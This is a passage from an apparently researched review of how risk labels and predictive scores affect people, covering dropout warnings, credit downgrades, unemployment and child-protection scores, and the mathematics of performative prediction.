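Legislators created public registers to warn people about those listed, whereas a school marks a 13-year-old as likely to drop out so that staff will help. If labels harm people mainly by singling them out, the school's label should do harm too, but if the harm comes from what officials do next, a label that brings help should do good. Credit records have nothing to do with crime either, but lenders use them to refuse people loans. The main outcomes in this section, such as graduation, borrowing and injuries, don't depend on whom the police are watching.

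### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the department turned to predicting which students might drop out after it asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts and the governor instead cut nearly $800 million from state school funding.

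DEWS uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, race, family income and the make-up of the school, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The department sets the cut-off at 78.5 percent and allows a margin of error, almost always 3 points either way. Pupils are therefore labelled high-risk if their estimate is below about 75.5 percent, low-risk if it is above about 81.5 percent, and moderate-risk if it is in between. About 11 percent of pupils are labelled high-risk and 6 percent moderate-risk. The department advises schools to act on high-risk pupils first, but lets schools choose between tutoring, counselling and anything else they can afford.

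Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who had a forecast in eighth grade. Of those labelled low-risk, 97 percent graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate-risk and 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. The forecasts ranked pupils well but underestimated nearly everyone's prospects.

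The 27-point gap between low-risk and high-risk pupils doesn't measure the label's effect. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing pupils just above and just below each risk threshold, in districts where staff logged on to see the forecasts at least once a year. A high-risk label, rather than a moderate-risk one, raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. A moderate-risk label, rather than a low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. Five points would be a large gain, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But fewer than 1,900 pupils were close enough to the high-risk threshold to be included in the comparison, so the data can't rule out that the label had no effect.

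The estimate combines any benefit from extra help with any harm from the label. It makes a large net harm unlikely, at least for pupils near the cutoff. It can't show whether schools did much with the forecasts. Logging on is a weak sign of use, and only 38 percent of the 80 districts that replied to a survey by The Markup said they used DEWS. One superintendent said the state had handed over the data and told them to "figure it out".

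The Markup reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation among high-risk pupils, but the estimate doesn't support so strong a claim. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, by García Mathewson for the same outlet, says more accurately that the researchers could not rule out a zero effect. The Markup also found that DEWS is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicts that a pupil won't graduate on time. Some of those predictions may have been sound when made and turned out wrong because the pupil got effective help, but in Wisconsin that explains only a small part of the figure. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the label raised graduation by 12 points, so most of the high-risk pupils who graduated would probably have done so anyway.

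### What pupils said, and who comes first

Wisconsin pupils told The Markup that the high-risk label was stigmatizing and discouraging. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Kenosha high school, said it makes pupils of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who thought her own schools had probably considered her high-risk, said of pupils on the list, "you're already labeling them". She said that people who cared about her and gave her a second chance had made the difference.

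These accounts are good evidence of how the label would feel but weaker evidence of its effects. The pupils were surprised to learn that DEWS existed, so it probably hadn't changed how they saw themselves. It could still affect them if teachers expect less of pupils flagged in red, a possibility The Markup raises but nobody has measured.

Schools can also restrict pupils using a label meant to help them. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. DEWS predicted graduation, not violence, and poor test scores and low family income might have contributed to a pupil's selection.

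Whether a racial disparity in the forecasts hurts or helps a group also depends on how schools use them. Perdomo and colleagues found that among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils had a score of around 35 percent and non-white pupils around 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would reach the white pupils before equally needy non-white ones. The Markup objects that false alarms are more common for Black and Hispanic pupils. The two findings are compatible, because a group with more pupils below the cutoff can have more false alarms even if its scores are less pessimistic. The ranking is unfair to non-white pupils if the label brings tutoring, and the false alarms are unfair to them if it brings a separate classroom.

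### Flagging schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin doesn't need to score individual pupils. They trained one model on everything DEWS uses, plus census and school-finance data, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. Of the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time in the full model's group and 68 percent in the school-level model's group.

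They argue that this difference hardly matters for targeting help. Suppose tutoring raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points. A pupil who already had a 98 percent chance could not gain that much, but neither group contains many pupils like that. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11 percent is about 7,150. Tutoring either group would produce about 360 extra graduates.

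The assumption that help adds the same 5 points in both groups is weak. If help instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, it would produce about 350 extra graduates in the full model's group, which has more such pupils, and about 290 in the other group. But help could also produce more extra graduates among pupils on the school-level list. They have better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating on time.

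A school-level list misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10 percent of pupils were not on that list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. But five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of its dropouts, and extra funding can give those schools smaller classes, which flagging individual pupils cannot do. Flagging a school also avoids labelling individual children, though teachers and employers may still think less of its pupils. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the argument for flagging schools depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and may not hold in a place like New York City.

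### Other school labels

Randomised trials of early warning systems give a similar picture. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues reported the results, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise. After a year, schools randomly assigned to adopt a warning system had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer pupils with low grade averages. The schools had great difficulty implementing the system, and one year is too short to see an effect on graduation. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached much the same conclusions. Both trials randomised schools rather than pupils, so neither isolates the effect of being flagged on an individual pupil.

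Results were better at Georgia State University. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a data-driven advising programme there raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The students got advisers as well as a forecast, so the result supports the advising, and a forecast alone might have had no effect.

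A label can affect the person who reads it even if nobody else acts on it. In Massachusetts, pupils received both a score on state tests and a label such as "Proficient" or "Advanced". In 2016, John Papay, Richard Murnane and John Willett compared pupils who scored just above and just below the cutoffs for these labels. Pupils on either side of a cutoff knew almost the same things, but among low-income pupils in cities, those who got the better label were more likely to go to college. The effect was concentrated among pupils who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college.

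This is the closest the evidence comes to a pure label effect. The better label brought no tutoring or punishment, so it must have worked mainly by changing what pupils, or their parents and teachers, thought the pupils could do. This supports labelling theorists' claims about self-image better than the arrest studies do. It also means that the worse label put some pupils off college, although no one intended it as a warning.

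### A bad credit rating by accident

People borrow less for years after going bankrupt, but they may have lost a job or fallen ill, and so would have borrowed less anyway. Peru's banking rules let researchers separate the effect of a bad credit rating from the effect of the trouble behind it. Each bank grades its customers from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss), and anyone can look up the grades. If a customer's banks disagree, they must all use the worst grade given by any bank that holds at least 20 percent of the customer's debt. Many Peruvians also borrowed in both soles and US dollars.

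Suppose a woman has fallen behind on a dollar loan that makes up 19 percent of her debt, and is up to date on a loan in soles from another bank that makes up the rest. If the dollar rises by 7 percent against the sol, the overdue loan passes 20 percent of her total debt, and the other bank has to downgrade her. A woman whose overdue loan was in soles would not be downgraded, even if her repayment record was no better.

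Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, compared borrowers whom exchange rates had put just above the threshold for a downgrade with those just below it. The two groups had similar debt, past ratings and numbers of banks. The downgrade was mild and had disappeared by the second year. Borrowing did not change in the first year, but downgraded borrowers' loan balances were more than 30 percent lower after two years and more than 35 percent lower after three. By then, they were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to have left the loan market altogether, compared with an average exit rate of 15 percent.

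Among borrowers with a loan in the courts for non-payment, those who were downgraded were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off at least one such loan within a year. Deterrence theory would predict this, since the downgrade served as a warning. But by the third year, downgraded borrowers were slightly more likely to have a loan in the courts. Garmaise and Natividad think losing credit left them less able to cope when something went wrong. Sampson and Laub describe the same kind of cumulative disadvantage for criminal records.

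Lenders had enough information to see what had happened, so it is unclear why they would hold a currency movement against a borrower. The rules also made banks set aside more money for downgraded loans, but that cost had disappeared before borrowing fell. Banks may have found it cheaper to apply one rule to everyone with a bad rating than to look into each case. Some borrowers may also have stopped applying because they expected a refusal, as Link's psychiatric patients withdrew before anyone rejected them. Garmaise and Natividad could not check this because they did not see loan applications.

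The size of the effect is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the two-year fall could be anywhere from 11 to 48 percent. In the main analysis, being just above the line on paper raised the chance that a loan really made up over 20 percent of the debt by only 13 percentage points. If the line affected credit only in this way, the people the rule actually caught must have lost nearly all their credit, which is a large loss for a mild downgrade that had disappeared by the second year. The main estimates also rely on a very flexible curve, which can bend sharply near a cut-off and exaggerate the jump.

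Garmaise and Natividad also applied the method to people whose banks had all given them the worst grade. They estimate that the rating itself accounts for 25 to 65 percent of the later fall in borrowing, depending on how long after the default they measured it, and that selection accounts for the rest.

### Deleting bad credit records

American credit bureaus delete some bankruptcy records after seven years and others after ten, depending on the type of bankruptcy. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used this difference to compare people whose bankruptcy flag had been deleted with people who still had one. In the published version, Dobbie and colleagues (2020) found that deletion led to large increases in credit limits and borrowing but had very little effect on employment or earnings. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences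 of Credit Flag Removals*, studied 246,000 people and also found that credit scores, card limits and card balances rose after flag removal.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found that in Sweden, one additional year of negative information on a person's credit file cut employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. Borrowing fell by only a quarter as much as wages. More people became self-employed and fewer moved, which is consistent with some employers checking credit records and turning people away.

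A few differences could explain the conflict. Dobbie and colleagues found that a hidden bankruptcy flag helps to predict whether someone will repay a loan but not how well they will do a job, so American employers have little reason to care about it. After seven years, many people with a flag may also have settled into a job with an employer who never checked, and deleting the flag would change nothing for them. An extra year with a flag soon after a default could do more damage. The American result therefore doesn't rule out that some people lost or were refused jobs because of a credit flag. Both results suggest less harm than a felony record caused in Texas, although the methods are too different for an exact comparison.

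Bos and colleagues add that the harm was greatest for the most creditworthy defaulters. A flag puts someone who missed payments once during an illness in the same category as someone who never intended to pay, and the first person has more to lose.

### Compulsory help for the unemployed

American states score people who claim unemployment benefits to find those likely to stay out of work longest, and require that group to attend job-search services. In the 1990s, Kentucky scored claimants from 1 to 20 and gave places to those with the highest scores first. If an office had five places left for eight people with the same score, it assigned the places at random.

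In a 2003 paper, Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues used these ties as an experiment. Within the ties, people selected at random spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits than those not selected, and earned over $1,000 more in the following year. Most of the difference came from people who left the benefit rolls early, often after receiving the letter telling them to attend but before attending anything. For some, the offer of help probably worked as a threat, either because they did not want the services or because they already had a job to go to.

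Everyone in a tie had the same score, so the experiment measures the effect of the compulsory services, not the label, much as the Philadelphia trial measured the effect of lighter supervision among low-risk people. It does show that people were not left worse off when a high score led to services. Black and colleagues also found little sign that the services did more for people with higher scores. The people most likely to struggle are not necessarily those who will benefit most from help, and Liu and colleagues argue that institutions too often treat the two predictions as the same.

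Even when a tool predicts the benefit directly, caseworkers may not use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool suggesting the most effective programme for each job seeker, and they largely ignored it. Austria's employment service developed a tool that instead scored people's chances of finding work, and critics objected to how it treated women and people without Austrian citizenship. Its designers planned to steer the more expensive courses towards people with middling chances, so a low score could have meant less help.

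### Scores that call attention to a child

When someone reports a child at risk, American child-protection workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county that investigates about 30 percent of reports. The score rated, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly decided for each household whether the workers could see the score.

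Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which depend much less on caseworkers' attention than child-protection files do. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index combining six kinds of admission associated with abuse and neglect. Only the index result is statistically significant at the usual level, and only just. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Overall hospital use did not fall significantly, so it is unlikely that parents were keeping injured children at home out of fear.

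The teams investigated no more families than before, either overall or among the high scorers. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate at each level of risk. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history summarised, they talked more about recent changes. The gains were largest among the fifth of children with the highest scores, so a high score appears to have protected children. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than they would have by simply investigating the highest scorers.

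An investigation can be intrusive for parents, and removing a child is far more drastic. Grimon and Mills found no detectable change in removals, but their trial was too small to find even a fairly large one. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were about 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when teams could not see the score, and about as likely when they could. The size of that change is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some groups. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Rittenhouse (2026) likewise found that a screening score narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals.

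The result for removals was different in a Northampton County trial that randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children with the highest scores, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that fall may have come from children living away from the parents who had been reported, but that would still be what the county wanted. Eiermann (2024) found smaller effects when counties in eight states adopted such tools for use during investigations. Officials confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often, with most of the drop among lower-risk children.

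### How caseworkers talk themselves out of a score

A score can affect a family only if someone acts on it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, some with a similar score and some without.

Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgement. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their judgement, they usually explained it away. One team set aside a 19 because the family's problems were in the past. In other cases, caseworkers said the tool could not take into account that the parents had already been referred to a counsellor. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not use any information about the new allegation.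 But caseworkers never questioned a score they agreed with, even though it left out the same information. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, a high score (a 16 and a 20) moved the decision towards taking action.

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions, and Grimon and Mills found almost none, yet children in the Grimon and Mills trial did better. One possible reason is timing. In Douglas County, teams opened the score after reaching a first view of the case, when it could do little more than support or contradict that view. In the other county, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence what they discussed. The two studies also measured different things, and an analysis of 207 transcripts could easily miss a change in a few decisions that mattered a great deal to a few children.

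### Does a helping label do better?

| Label | Who acts on it | What follows | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dropout risk, Wisconsin | School staff | Whatever the school chooses | Graduation up 5 points, possibly zero |
| Better test word, Massachusetts | The pupil | Nothing official | More low-income city pupils go to college |
| Accidental downgrade, Peru | Banks | Less credit | Loan balances down by over 30% after two years |
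| Extra year of bad credit, Sweden | Lenders and employers | Refusals | Employment down 3 points |
| High unemployment score, Kentucky | Employment office | Compulsory services | 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits, higher earnings |
| Child-risk score, Colorado | Child-protection teams | Better-chosen investigations | Injury admissions down 21% |

The clearest harm comes from credit records, which institutions use to turn people down. None of the labels meant to bring help did measurable harm. They helped most when they led to a definite action, such as an investigation or a summons to the job centre, and least when a school received a list but no money. Labels can therefore exclude people even when no crime is involved, though they do not have to.

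How flagged people were treated explains more of this pattern than the programmes' good intentions do. Racine's schools used a graduation forecast to separate pupils, Kentucky's offer of help seems to have worked partly as a threat, and a child-protection score that helps a child may lead to a parent losing custody. These studies also mostly measured the outcomes the programmes were trying to improve. The Colorado study didn't measure whether mothers lost their jobs because of a second investigation, and the Wisconsin figures can't show whether pupils who graduated felt written off.

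The comparison also covers different people, outcomes and countries, so something other than the treatment could explain part of the pattern. A better test would keep the label the same and change what follows it. Wisconsin could do this by paying for tutors for high-risk pupils in schools chosen by lottery and giving the other schools only the list of those pupils.

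## Mathematical models of predictions that change their own outcomes

A dropout warning looks wrong if the school helps the pupil and the pupil graduates, but it looks right if the school moves the pupil to a separate classroom and the pupil drops out. Once an institution acts on a score, the score's accuracy depends partly on that action, and an action that harms the person can make the score more accurate. Developers test most scoring systems for accuracy, but as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody holds those systems accountable for whether the people they score end up better off.

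### A wrong score that looks right

Suppose a court uses a model to score two groups of 1,000 people, and 20 percent of each group would reoffend if the court did nothing. The model correctly gives group B a score of 20 percent but wrongly gives group A 30 percent. The court puts everyone who scores 30 percent under strict supervision, which causes some of them to lose their jobs and raises the group's risk of reoffending by 10 percentage points. In group A, 300 people then reoffend, compared with 200 in group B.

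An auditor would probably approve this model. It appears calibrated, because 30 percent of the people who scored 30 percent reoffended, as did 20 percent of those who scored 20 percent. It also appears able to distinguish reoffenders from non-reoffenders, which statisticians call discrimination (the term has nothing to do with unfairness). On the measure used for Virginia's sentencing score, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender is 57 percent, counting ties as half. If the court had ignored the score, that figure would have been 50 percent, no better than chance.

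Virginia's own figure was about 58 percent. That accuracy probably didn't come from harm, since people just above the cut-off there faced fewer new charges than people just below it. Still, the example shows that a score can be about as accurate without containing any information about who was riskier to begin with.

Suppose group A's true risk is 30 percent and the model predicts this correctly. The court gives the group job placements, which lower its risk by 10 points, to 20 percent.

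| | Risk if the court does nothing | Score | Effect of treatment | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful case, group A | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 30% |
| Harmful case, group B | 20% | 20% | none | 20% |
| Helpful case, group A | 30% | 30% | −10 points | 20% |
| Helpful case, group B | 20% | 20% | none | 20% |

In the helpful case, the model seems to overstate group A's risk by half and fail to distinguish between the groups. If the court stopped using the model for those reasons, group A would lose the job placements and 100 more people would reoffend.

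The harmful case is a quantitative version of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and the helpful case is a self-defeating prophecy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 publications, gives hospital examples of both. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

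The extra 10 points in the harmful case could also be a detection effect, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

### Retraining on data that the model helped to produce

Performative predictions are predictions whose use changes the outcome they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea its mathematical form. (Juan Perdomo later led the study of Wisconsin's dropout forecasts.) Standard machine learning assumes that people's characteristics and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. If m is a model, D(m) is the distribution that results when an institution acts on m's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues then define three things:

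performative risk of m = average error of m on D(m)

m is performatively stable if, for every other model n: average error of m on D(m) ≤ average error of n on D(m)

m is performatively optimal if, for every other model n: average error of m on D(m) ≤ average error of n on D(n)

"Risk" here means a model's average error, not a person's chance of offending. A stable model is the most accurate one for the data that its own use produces. To find an optimal model, we would have to test each alternative on the data that its use would produce, which nobody has observed.

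A version of their coin-flipping example shows the difference. Without any forecast, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would reoffend. A forecast moves each group's rate further from 50 percent, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50 percent. If the court forecasts 60 percent for group A, the true rate becomes 62 percent. If it retrains the model on the new data and forecasts 62 percent, the rate becomes 62.4 percent. Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, which forecasts 62.5 percent for group A. That forecast matches the outcome, so further retraining doesn't change it.

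The optimal model forecasts a rate of 66.7 percent for group A, but the actual rate then rises only to 63.3 percent. Although the model overstates group A's risk, its average squared error is lower than the stable model's because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individuals slightly easier to predict. The most accurate model therefore does more harm to group A than the stable one does. Group B benefits equally in this example, but the definitions of stable and optimal models don't count crimes or harm to people, so a court that wants less crime has to measure crime separately.

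Retraining means replacing each model with the one that best fits the data produced under the last:

next model = the model with the lowest average error on D(current model)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes a little, β measures how abruptly the slope of the error can change, and γ measures how sharply the error curves around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example above, every round cuts that distance to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable model is close to the optimal one if the model influences the data only slightly.

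Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. In the simplest example, the bad outcome always happens if the forecast is below 50 percent and never happens otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 100 percent and zero. The helpful court also goes back and forth. After the job placements work, the retrained model predicts 20 percent for both groups, so the court stops the placements, group A's rate returns to 30 percent, and the next model flags group A again.

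The harmful court's model is already stable, since retraining it on reoffending rates of 30 and 20 percent returns the same scores. A model that gave both groups 20 percent would also be stable, because nobody would get strict supervision and both rates would stay at 20 percent. The harmful model causes 100 extra people to reoffend, but the court could not tell from data collected under it that the other stable model exists. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a worse case, in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

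### One person's outcome and the whole population's

A forecast can change what happens to the person it concerns, an effect computer scientists call outcome performativity. It can also change who is in the data. Suppose a bank lends to 50 safe borrowers, who each have a 10 percent chance of default, and 50 risky ones, who each have a 30 percent chance. The overall default rate is 20 percent. The bank raises interest rates, and half of the safe borrowers go elsewhere. The default rate among those who remain is 23 percent, although nobody's own chance of default has changed. This rise comes from selection caused by the bank's model, so a researcher would be wrong to attribute it to a label effect. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market of this kind.

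People can also react by changing the model's inputs. To test retraining, Perdomo and colleagues took real credit records and simulated applicants altering details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. They assumed these changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted, so the test covers gaming a score but not harm caused by one.

The effect of a label on one person can also depend on how many others have the same label. A school with two tutors may give a pupil an hour of help a day if it flags only one more, but a few minutes each if it flags 100 more. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that in such cases changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone. Comparisons of people just above and just below a cut-off measure something close to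 the effect of changing one person's prediction. Chen and Shapiro raised the same problem when they suggested that moving a prisoner to minimum security might help him and harm his new neighbours.

### Harm that keeps a model's accuracy high

Doctors face the same problem when they use forecasts to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats patients who gain nothing and withholds treatment from those who would have benefited. The untreated patients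 die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model better at distinguishing longer survivors from shorter ones.

One study examined the simplest version of this problem, in which patients fall into two groups and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only one group. The new policy changes outcomes in only one of the groups, so the change in the model's discrimination (how well it separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't) shows whether the policy did harm.

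| Before the model | With the model | Discrimination improves | Discrimination worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only people with a good forecast treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only people with a good forecast treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only people at high risk treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only people at high risk treated | Harm | Benefit |

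The imaginary court that put group A under strict supervision and the one that offered job placements both belong in the last row. If a treatment helps everybody and an institution starts giving it to high-risk people, the score always gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk people, so the fall in accuracy is a sign of success. Liu and colleagues report that a widely used American sepsis alert missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis in an outside check. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, results like this could reflect a poor model or good treatment of the patients it flagged, and the accuracy figures can't show which.

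They also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after an institution starts using it, the institution either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the change made no difference. The result is surprising because regulators and hospitals usually find steady calibration reassuring. A court could use it as a rough check. If a score is calibrated both before and after judges start acting on it, their actions probably had little effect on reoffending. This check is weaker than the proof, because harm to some people with a given score could cancel out help to others with the same score.

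The evidence for how often harmful models keep their accuracy comes from simulations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found such models with ordinary treatment effects, and in some cases the discrimination measure rose by more than 10 percentage points. But their table applies only if everyone or no one got the treatment before the model was introduced, and if the mix of people stayed the same. It can't be applied directly to bail because most courts already detained some defendants and released others before they adopted a score.

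Acting on a forecast can destroy the evidence that could correct it. When doctors predict that a patient in a coma will do badly, they may withdraw life support, and nobody can then learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) focuses on this loss of knowledge rather than on the moral problem of a wrong prediction. Pretrial detention hides mistakes differently, because a jailed defendant can't commit a crime outside, whether or not the score was right.

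*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would help if those decisions had left some high-risk people unaffected. If the decisions affect everyone above a cut-off, there are no unaffected high-risk cases to learn from.

### Can ordinary records reveal a prediction's effect?

Unlike a judge's decision, a score depends only on recorded facts, so a researcher who has those facts knows everything that determined the score. But two people with identical files always get the same score, so the researcher can't compare people with the same file but different scores to measure the score's effect.

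Suppose a score adds 10 points for each earlier arrest, and reoffending rises by 5 percentage points per arrest. The arrests might account for the whole rise, or they might account for 3 percentage points while the higher score leads officials to do things that add the other 2. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many there are. They differ only in what would happen if the court changed the score. If the score added 5 points per arrest instead of 10, reoffending would still rise by 5 percentage points per arrest under the first explanation, but by 4 under the second.

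Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that records alone cannot settle such questions when the score is a fixed function of the file. They also describe three situations in which records can:

- **Randomness.** If the institution adds a little random noise to scores, similar people get different ones. Researchers can then estimate the effect of any score that a given person had some chance of receiving. Lenders can't easily do this, because they would have to set interest rates partly by lottery.
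- **Cut-offs.** If the institution turns scores into categories, researchers can use a regression discontinuity. It gives an effect for people near the line, and for others only if the effects of the file and of the category simply add together.
- **Complexity.** Suppose true risk rises in a straight line with arrests, but the score curves upwards. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the score.

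The last of these is the least convincing for risk scores. Developers train a score on real outcomes, so it will tend to curve where risk itself curves, and the researcher would have to know that the true relationship was simpler than the model.

The researchers tested all three on American census data with simulated effects of predictions added. With a fixed linear score, a model that took the earlier predictions into account did worse under a new scoring system than one that ignored them. With a small amount of noise in the score, the model that used the predictions did well. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they didn't check whether the assumptions are true of any court. The method also works only if the institution saved the scores people received, and many data sets leave these out.

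When a score affects people only through an official's decision, random variation in those decisions is enough to estimate the score's effect, even if the score itself is fixed. Studies that compare strict and lenient judges rely on this kind of variation.

If an institution can assign predictions at random, it can test directly whether they matter. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive how many people such a test needs. If a proportion p of people have the outcome after one prediction and q after the other, then with s = p + q:

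people per group = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2 × (p − q)²)

The formula gives 144 people per group for rates of 30 and 20 percent, and about 3,200 for rates of 22 and 20 percent. These figures are too low for most purposes, because a test of that size would detect the effect only about half of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes roughly twice as many people. The formula also assumes that the prediction affects everybody alike. If a label raised the risk of half the people by 10 percentage points and lowered it by 10 for the other half, the test would show no effect.

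### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

A more direct remedy, which researchers now attempt and call prediction under intervention, is to estimate risk under a named treatment or under none. An ordinary model trained on past records predicts what happens to people under whatever mix of treatments they got. In the helpful court, the retrained figure of 20 percent for group A is the risk with a job placement, but the court reads it as the risk with or without one. Prediction under intervention would give the court two numbers for group A: 30 percent without a placement and 20 percent with one.

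In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge needs to know a defendant's risk both with and without cash bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released without cash bail. Cash bail would cut the chance to 10 percent for one and raise it to 40 percent for the other, but a conventional risk score treats them alike. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into those who would not be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without cash bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. They call the last group "backlash", and it is the group that concerns labelling theory.

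Nobody can see which group a defendant belongs to, but researchers can still compare overall decision-making methods if they assign a value to each possible outcome and are willing to add up the values.

Their data come from 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where chance decided whether the judge saw a pretrial score. When the score recommended release and the judge had not seen it, 9.8 percent of defendants released without cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. Cash bail might have made new arrests more likely, or judges might have given it to the riskier defendants. To separate the two, Imai and colleagues assume that they have recorded everything that influenced the judges. That is more believable here than in most studies, because the judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files,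 including the arresting officers' written accounts. But the trial did not randomise who got bail, so estimates of its effect still rest on that assumption.

Other recent work approaches the missing outcomes differently:

- *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that a judge needs to know the chance of violence given release, and that rearrests among released defendants measure it. But judges release people they consider safer, so these figures may understate the risk of those they hold. Released defendants may also be on bail or under supervision, so this is not their risk without any treatment.
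- *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses differences between New York City judges to study how much misconduct there would be if everyone were released. Some defendants would be held by any judge, and for them the answer depends on assumptions.
- *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines a method that predicts untreated outcomes with a model built before the treatment existed. For the harmful court, an older model would predict 20 percent for group A, and the observed 30 percent would expose the harm. The method fails if anything else changed in the meantime, such as how often police make arrests.

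Lenders often record their own decisions, such as a loan's interest rate, as if they were facts about the borrower. A group to whom a bank has always given harsh terms will then look like a group of bad borrowers. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the loan's size, length and interest rate as treatments that can affect repayment. The paper applies this method to four real lending data sets, but the method assumes that no hidden factor, such as a loan officer's private impression of an applicant, affects both the terms and repayment.

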